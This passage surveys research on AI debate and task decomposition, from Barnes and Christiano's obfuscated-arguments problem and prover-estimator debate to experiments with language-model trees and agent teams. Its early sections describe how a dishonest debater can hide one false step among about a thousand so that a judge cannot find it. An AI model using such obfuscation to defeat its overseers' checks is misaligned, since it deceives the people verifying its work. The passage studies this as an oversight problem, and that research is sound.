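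One remaining problem was that an honest debater could be fairly sure an argument was wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes ran into this when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water squirts further from one pipe.

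Barnes and colleagues explain that a debate about counting can fail in the same way. Suppose both debaters know how many primes lie below a billion but can only estimate the count for most shorter ranges. The dishonest debater claims ten too many and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. The honest debater can't tell which half is wrong, so has to guess. After twenty halvings there are about a million short ranges, and at most about ten contain an error. An honest debater who guesses every time has roughly a one in 100,000 chance of reaching one.

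### One false step among a thousand

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that a conclusion is false, but the argument for it is long, and neither knows which few steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct.

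Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments. Take a false claim F and a statement A that neither debater can settle, with about a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these steps imply F. In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, step 2 is false. If A is false, step 1 is false and step 2 is true. Either way, exactly one step is wrong, and the honest debater doesn't know which.

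The dishonest debater can then defend each step with two further steps, using another unsettled statement B. To support step 1, for instance, they argue that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both of these steps are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The argument now has four steps at the bottom, counting the two for step 2, and still only one of them is false. After ten rounds it has 1,024 steps at the bottom, of which one is false.

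If a judge checks 50 of these steps at random, they have about a 5% chance of finding the false one. An honest argument of the same length has no false steps. A judge who starts out thinking the two kinds of argument are equally likely, and finds nothing wrong in 50 steps, should be only 51% confident that the argument is honest. To reach 95%, they would have to check about 970 of the 1,024 steps, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

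Barnes and Christiano found they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, even though real arguments aren't made of abstract statements. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest argument trees had about 30 steps each with less than half of each tree written out, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

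This is worrying, but it doesn't show how often honest debaters lose, because the team was small and reported no success rates. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might also limit amplification, even though nobody in an amplification tree is trying to win. A reply in the comments explains that the tree may include questions the model can't answer. The model guesses, and one wrong guess can spoil the result. A tree with a wrong guess looks the same as a sound one unless somebody unpacks the whole tree.

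They had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion with an argument that people can follow step by step, even if the full argument would be impossibly long. They came to think that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws. They also believe that many important decisions lack either kind of argument. For example, an expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence, yet the expert may be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

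### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the second debater has to do. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. He only has to say how likely each part is to be right:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her argument into a few sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, including how they depend on each other.
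3. Alice picks a sub-claim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. Alice splits that sub-claim, and Bob gives new estimates for its parts. Alice gains points if these contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction.
5. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. Bob's last estimate then has to stand up against that judgement.

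Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten sub-claims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw by saying that one sub-claim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. To score, Alice must show that one of his estimates is wrong. She picks a sub-claim that is probably true, but Bob already gave it a 90% chance, so he is only 10 percentage points off. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by one point, and then by a tenth of a point, so she earns almost nothing.

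Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses in this game, there is a Bob with computing power comparable to hers who keeps her average reward low. They also prove that an honest Alice can secure a definite reward against any Bob, but only if she can answer every question in her tree and her argument is stable.

Stability limits how much small doubts can add up. If each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

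probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*,

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. If a conclusion needs all ten sub-claims, *ρ* is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly wrong. But suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so *ρ* is only 4 however many studies there are.

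Without stability, a dishonest Bob could defeat a true argument by expressing a slight doubt about each step. Alice would know the doubts were unjustified, but no single estimate would be far enough off for her to prove it.

The proof also has practical limits. Its bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each split. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find a good Bob some other way. The paper's first version also had an error in its definition of stability. The three researchers who found and fixed it became co-authors on the July 2026 revision.

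### Does the protocol solve the original problem?

When the protocol appeared in June 2025, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She thought these arguments were still a problem for methods based on recursive decomposition, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading.

When asked, she said she had always seen the difficulty as getting true arguments accepted, rather than rejecting false ones. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to recognise the true arguments among them. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

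Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable, so it rejects both. This improves safety because a dishonest Alice can no longer win just by hiding the flaw. But the cases it leaves unsolved are the ones that matter most for whether hard reasoning can be divided up.

One reason Barnes saw for hope is that the problem may seldom arise in practice. Her recipe might not work for every claim, and debaters might usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. She suspected that the honest debaters in her own experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Against this, she cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. The model may learn what a sentence means without having a compact argument for it.

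The other hope is a protocol that identifies when debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one, so that their failure to find one counts as real evidence. A mathematician who understands every lemma in a proof and finds no flaw has real evidence that the proof is correct, but someone who searches for the factors of a huge number and finds none has little evidence that it has none.

### The price of a fragile argument

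Two results from 2026 make the connection between fragility and the resources required more precise. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler game for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses if Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

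Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of published papers support her view, when in fact most don't. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive must be false examples, so Bob has at least a ¼ chance of finding one by checking a single paper at random from those she counts. If she says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one false example is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

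Over *d* levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this bound is one in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching the lie. That is far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the complete tree if each claim splits into 99 sub-claims. But if every sub-claim has to be true, *ρ* is 99 and this advantage disappears.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can consult human judgement only by asking about individual claims. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob. This result is the closest thing in this literature to a proof of the barrier explanation, but it applies only to reasoning that is fragile however people arrange it. It also assumes that checking one of the claims at the bottom reveals nothing about the others, whereas someone who understands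 a subject can often learn about one claim by checking another.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a second debater. It shows that a person can verify an AI system's work with a few spot checks if a small share of wrong judgements wouldn't change the result. It cites a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation, since some results depend on every judgement being right.

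Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, much as Ought did with ensembling. This makes the verdict on each step more reliable, but it helps much less when an argument has 1,024 essential steps, because somebody still has to pick the false step to ask about. Independent lines of evidence would help more, since the conclusion could still hold if one of them failed.

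### Did Ought run into this problem?

Ought's failures look more ordinary than obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, even somebody who knows that the conclusion is false can't feasibly find the flaw. In the SAT sessions, nobody was defending a false conclusion, and most of the trees didn't finish. The relay's Step Numbers program comes closer to an obfuscated argument, because successive players missed its one wrong line, but a simple test would probably have exposed the error.

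The 2019 judging game had a malicious expert, and one of its trees ran for two months without a verdict. A hidden flaw could have contributed to that. However, both experts had the full review, which was short enough to reread whenever they liked. The problems Ought reported were careless misreadings and trees that kept growing, not honest experts struggling to find the lie.

The film-review experiment is the clearest case. Its weakest-link rule made the arguments as fragile as possible, because every step had to hold. But each tree had only about four steps and the judges checked them all, so every flaw was in a step they checked. In the argument about the film that China had banned, anyone who knew the review could have pointed to the bad step if the rules had let experts use their own words.

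OpenAI's team had run into several of the same problems and found at least partial solutions. Its debaters could prolong a debate indefinitely, so the team deducted a small part of their score if they continued, whereas Ought's judges could keep asking questions without penalty. When an argument's claims were individually true but misleading together, the team let debaters dispute which answer the claims supported. It also screened out inattentive judges with five critical-reasoning questions.

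Barnes and Christiano concluded that hidden flaws were the main obstacle left only after they had dealt with these problems. Ought stopped while its judges were still making ordinary mistakes on arguments of about four steps, so its experiments provide almost no evidence about how people would cope with an argument of a thousand steps.

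## Decomposition with language models as the workers

Researchers can test the execution explanation by replacing the human workers with language models. Models don't get tired or drop out halfway through a tree, and small ones are cheap enough for trees with a million steps. Isolation is also easier to enforce because a model receives only the text included in each request, or call, whereas Ought's participants could piece a passage together over several assignments. If those participants failed mainly because they were inexperienced and short of time, trees of model calls should do much better.

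A success with language models is weaker evidence for decomposition if a person planned every step in advance, because Ought left that planning to its participants. It is also weaker evidence if the workers could see most of the task, or if a single model given the whole task does equally well with the same amount of compute.

### The first attempts

In 2019, while its experiments with people judging album reviews were still running, Ought built a system around GPT-2 to answer Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that each combine several facts, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended is the newest. The system split each question into sub-questions, looked them up on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

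Ought also found that GPT-2 could learn to split estimation questions only if the examples followed a strict format. An example about the number of cells in a frog had to name the frog's volume and the volume of one cell, then give the formula for combining them. Ought considered the results weak evidence that this kind of training might be promising.

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise whole books. As Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues explain in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), the model summarised small sections, then summarised those summaries, and continued until it had a summary of the entire text. Every section got the same instruction, so nobody had to think of good sub-questions. But the model summarised early sections without access to the later ones, so it could leave out details that mattered later. In the orchard story, a first-level summary could easily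 omit the neighbour's price.

Reppert and colleagues at Ought describe the group's return to decomposition, now with language models doing the sub-tasks. A developer starts with a simple split, such as finding the relevant section of a medical paper and then asking what placebo the trial used. The developer runs it on papers with known answers, finds the step that fails and improves it. For example, if the model struggles with papers that report several experiments, the developer can have it list the experiments first and then ask it about each one separately.

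On papers held back for testing, accuracy rose on all three tasks:

| Task | Simpler baseline | After iterated decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assess whether participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains on real reading tasks, but a person designed almost all of the decomposition while looking at the correct answers. Reppert and colleagues also say that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model use long texts better. A model that read long papers well might not have needed the decompositions.

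They also cite Press and colleagues (2022), who found that a model got about 40% of questions wrong even among those where it had answered every sub-question correctly. Combining the answers, which is the final step in any tree, is therefore a separate task from answering the sub-questions.

### A million steps without an error

Small errors accumulate quickly in a large tree. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a system called MAKER, tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier work, leading models that had to list all the moves themselves could solve the puzzle with five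 or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

MAKER uses a separate set of calls for every move:

1. The software gives GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the current position, the previous move and a rule. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone.
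2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards any reply in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.
4. It repeats the call until one reply is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It passes the winning move and position to the next set of calls, which see nothing else of what came before.

The third step works because confused replies tend to be long. Roughly one in ten replies of more than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies. In one long reply, the model misjudged which disks it could move, stated that its conclusion contradicted the rule, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

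The fourth step keeps errors from accumulating. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, replies are independent, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then

P(step is right) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ).

The chance of finishing without an error is this number multiplied by itself once for every step. If one reply in a thousand is wrong, the results are:

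| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of 1,048,575 steps without an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically none |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of four votes would be enough for a 95% chance of success on a task a thousand times longer.

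Voting also depends on giving each call only a few steps. If a call had to produce 5,000 moves in a row and got each one right 99.9% of the time, fewer than one reply in a hundred would be entirely correct, and the replies would almost never agree. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost therefore rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

The full system completed the puzzle with no errors. Most moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18 because the model repeatedly misidentified the top disk on a peg. Errors at that step clearly weren't independent, and the correct reply won only because it was still the most common.

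Ought's film-review judges had the same problem to a much greater degree. For the depth-5 trees Ought hoped to build to accept 90% of true claims, judges would have had to pass 99.93% of sound steps. If each judge had been right 80% of the time, independently of the others, Ought could have reached that rate by collecting judgments on each step until one verdict led by six votes. This would have taken about ten judgments per step, a few more than Ought collected. But requiring a larger lead doesn't correct the error when a quotation misleads most of the judges who read it.

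MAKER is therefore good evidence that error need not grow faster than a tree's reach when every step has a definite answer that most workers find. The workers were truly context-limited and were weak models by 2025 standards. But people supplied the strategy and the size of the steps, although Meyerson and colleagues note that models usually suggest the same strategy when not given one. The result extends Elkins's lambda calculus exercise from exact software to unreliable workers, and both use tasks with well-known rules.

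Meyerson and colleagues used models' error rates on single moves to estimate how far a single model would get without dividing the task. They didn't test this by giving a single model the same budget. They acknowledge that a single model could also solve the puzzle by writing a short program, but they wanted to study how reliably models carry out many steps.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER that finds its own decomposition. Some model calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this on each half. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. This is the kind of positive control that Ought's experiments lacked. Meyerson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether there are important problems for which a decomposition is impossible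 or too hard to find.

### Models that choose their own splits

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every problem a computer can solve has a recursive decomposition, and that using it can exponentially reduce the context needed. In the paper's design, a model solves each sub-task in a fresh context and returns only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same strict isolation, with each call reading only its own part of the work. Ought wanted its workers to operate in much the same way. As with the lambda calculus, though, proving that a decomposition exists doesn't help the worker find it.

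In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let models look for decompositions themselves. Their software stores the full text outside the model. The main model, called the root, at first receives only the text's length, a short passage from its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes small programs that open passages, split them up and send the pieces to other model calls with a question. Pointers in Ought's Mosaic similarly let a worker pass on a text without reading it.

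The calls below the root receive only what the root sends them. The root has more freedom than a Mosaic participant because it can go back to the text many times and change its plan after each reply.

Two of the tests require attention to nearly everything in the text. In the first, the model has to classify almost every entry in a long list and then answer a question about the totals. The second requires it to consider almost every pair of entries. The table gives the scores out of 100 for GPT-5, which sent its sub-calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and for Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from China:

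| Set-up | GPT-5, entries | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, entries | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undivided model | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Programs but no sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The undivided model did much worse even though both texts fit comfortably into GPT-5's context window, the most text it can process at once. But this isn't a fair test of decomposition, because the undivided model couldn't run programs and cost a third to half as much per question.

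The second and third rows are a better comparison because both systems could run programs but only one could delegate. For GPT-5, delegation raised the score on pairs from 43.9 to 58.0 and cut the average cost from $0.69 to $0.33. On entries, it raised the score by 20 points for six cents more. The tests had only 50 questions about entries and 20 about pairs, but this is some of the best evidence that splitting up a reading task can work better than doing it whole at a similar cost.

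Extra depth helped GPT-5 and mostly hurt Qwen3-Coder. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to programming mistakes, which Qwen3-Coder made often and which spread when its sub-calls also wrote programs. With the same design and tasks, GPT-5's results therefore matched what the execution explanation predicts, while Qwen3-Coder's matched what the barrier explanation predicts. This favours the execution explanation for these tasks, because a real barrier should have stopped both models. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that deeper recursion led to redundant sub-calls and a very large increase in the amount of text. Ought's judges had similarly produced excessively large trees by asking another question whenever they were unsure.

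Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that separates finding a decomposition from carrying it out. They used LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems built from sub-problems that depend on each other, and gave some runs hints from people about how to divide them. The table shows the percentage that GPT-5.2 solved:

| Subject | Undivided | Splitting unaided | Splitting with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
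| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, a capable model did far worse when it had to decide how to split a problem than when it worked on the problem whole. With hints, it did slightly better than it did on the whole problem. The model and tools were the same with and without hints, so most of the loss came from splitting problems badly. The large gains in logic and chess are harder to credit to decomposition, because the recursive version could also run programs and the version that worked on the whole problem couldn't.

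This is close to what happened at Ought. Its participants had to find their own sub-questions and struggled, whereas crowd workers who followed steps planned by researchers did well. GPT-5.2 doesn't get tired or misunderstand an exercise through lack of interest, so its failures in mathematics suggest that finding a decomposition is hard in itself, and that Ought's volunteers didn't struggle only because they lacked the skill.

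Splitting up problems may still be a skill that workers can learn. Zhang and colleagues found that examples of good splits improved a model's first attempt even when the examples came from a different kind of task. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 selected records of a larger model splitting up unrelated tasks. The median improvement across their four tests was 28%.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports the less encouraging result that untrained models were generally poor at dividing up long documents. One delegated so much that it spent more than $300 on a test of 100 questions, built enormous delegation trees, and counted some things more than once. The same models did better when they read the whole document.

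Trial and error wasn't a practical way to fix this, because the models rarely found a good strategy that training could reward. The researchers had to teach the models a strategy by example. In one strategy, each worker reads the next slice of the document, updates a running tally and hands the rest to a new worker, much like Ought's relay but with a fixed format for the notes. Ought had reached a similar conclusion in 2019, when it stopped waiting for its judges to discover strategies through play.

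### One model against a team

Other studies compare a single model with a team of models that plan, divide the work and send each other messages. Most of these teams aren't context-limited in Ought's sense, but the comparisons show when dividing the work is worth the overhead.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The effect of using a team depended on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, about 81% higher than a single model's 34.9%. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single model. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, teams made almost no difference.

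Finance tasks divide naturally. One worker can read official filings while another looks at the news and a third assesses the effect on operations, without waiting for each other's results. The steps of the Minecraft tasks have to be done in order. To make a diorite wall, a single model looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two workers were unnecessary, because looking up the recipe was instant and everyone could already see the inventory.

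In one team design, members had no contact with each other and software simply joined their results. This design, the closest to isolated workers, scored lower than the other three on five of the six sets of tasks. The result supports Byrnes's view that people working on connected problems need to talk, though these workers had no carefully prepared sub-tasks that might have made talking unnecessary.

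Kim and colleagues estimate that a team tends to do worse than a single model once the single model succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On a set of real programming problems, where single models averaged 52%, all four team designs did slightly worse. The threshold is only a rough guide, because their formula explains about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. They matched teams and single models on the maximum number of reasoning rounds, but by their own figures teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance, so some of the gains from teamwork could come from extra computation.

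Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this more strictly. They gave a single model and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens, and asked questions that require linking several facts. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions:

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
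| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Planned steps, one after another | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Separate sub-tasks in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles, each with the whole question | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Several full answers, then a choice | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

Teams beat the single model only with the smallest budget, which Tran and Kiela consider too small for any useful reasoning. With the largest budget, the three designs in which several workers worked on the whole question nearly matched the single model, while the two that split the question remained behind.

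Tran and Kiela also examined one model's answers, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,175 of the harder questions. The single model was right and the step-by-step team wrong on 124, and the reverse was true on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other items, which sometimes helped but more often led it away from the question. In 23 cases the team wrote down the right answer at an intermediate step but didn't give it as the final answer.

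They offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *C* be everything a single model can see, *Y* the right answer, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. A message can leave information out but can't add any about the answer, so

information about *Y* in *C* ≥ information about *Y* in *M*.

An ideal reader of the full context is therefore at least as accurate as an ideal reader of the messages. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't account for the effort of reasoning. If *C* is a pair of large numbers and *M* is their product, *M* contains no information that isn't in *C*, yet a worker who needs the product is much better off with *M*. Decomposition is supposed to save this kind of effort, and the argument can't rule that out.

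It does help to explain the exceptions. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single model was still ahead, but at 70% the step-by-step team clearly did better. Splitting the work can help when a single model can't make good use of its context, which is also where recursive language models do well.

Newer and stronger models gain less from delegating to parallel helpers. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had models build entire programs from specifications. Letting a main model delegate to parallel helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, achieved most of that gain for far less money when a single sentence told it to try out a reference program first. The gain from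 delegating also shrank with the later GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked its own work more.

One of the benefits came from working with less context, which doesn't require dividing up the problem. A single model that regularly began a new, empty conversation made faster early progress than one that continued its old conversation. Fresh starts may also have helped Ought's relay with Prize Strings.

### What agent teams share in practice

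By late 2026, companies were selling teams of AI agents that were organized much more like an office than like one of Ought's trees. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes agents that pick tasks from a shared list and can message one another as they work, usually with one agent leading the team. In its main example, 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a C compiler of 100,000 lines. A compiler is a large and difficult program, so the example shows that many workers with separate contexts can produce something substantial together. But programmers have known for decades how to divide a compiler into stages, and they can test each stage automatically.

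*Claude Code agent teams* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that each worker in a team has its own context window and full access to the tools, and that a team uses three to seven times as many tokens as a single session. A separate context window limits what a worker reads at once, but the worker can look up whatever else it needs, which Ought's judges couldn't do. Microtask programmers, Polymath's mathematicians and today's agent teams all had some way to get missing context, and this may be an important reason they succeeded.

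Teams still run into trouble when one member lacks information that another has. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes a team in which only the database agent had the exact specifications of its tools. About three quarters of the orders to change records didn't go through exactly as written. Some of these departures may have been sensible corrections, but they show how often an order left out something the worker needed.

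### When the worker can do the whole task

Stronger models make better workers, but they also make it harder to tell whether decomposition helped. A current model can read an entire SAT passage or album review in one call and answer questions about it. If a tree of such models gets the right answer, one of them may have recognised the solution by itself. The relay had the same problem, because a player might have ignored the notes and solved a puzzle alone.

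A language model can also get around a context limit by using text it memorized in training. The film and album reviews that Ought used had been on the internet for years, and so had solutions to many Project Euler puzzles. A model given only 650 characters of a famous review may have memorized the rest. Experimenters can't easily remove what a model has already learned, even if they limit the text it gets in each call.

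Using weak workers avoids much of this difficulty. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compares nine models, from one small enough to run on an ordinary computer to one of the strongest available. After the researchers divided up the work, all nine scored the same on the sub-tasks. On the one task that didn't decompose, stronger models still did better. If a tree works equally well with weak and strong workers, its success probably comes from the decomposition and not from a worker that could have solved the whole problem alone.

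However, the method gets these results by using ordinary software for everything that follows fixed rules and the model only for the rest, so somebody has to work out beforehand which parts follow rules. The task that didn't decompose is also a reason not to generalise from the ones that did, because researchers tend to build their systems around work they know how to divide.

A closer test of Ought's hypothesis would use questions about tone, irony or the strength of an argument, in texts written after the model's training. The same model would answer once with the whole text and once through isolated calls, using the same amount of compute each time, and no person would plan how to split the task. None of these studies makes that comparison. The closest tests, which used long lists and compound problems, suggest that models are much more reliable at carrying out a good decomposition than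 at finding one.
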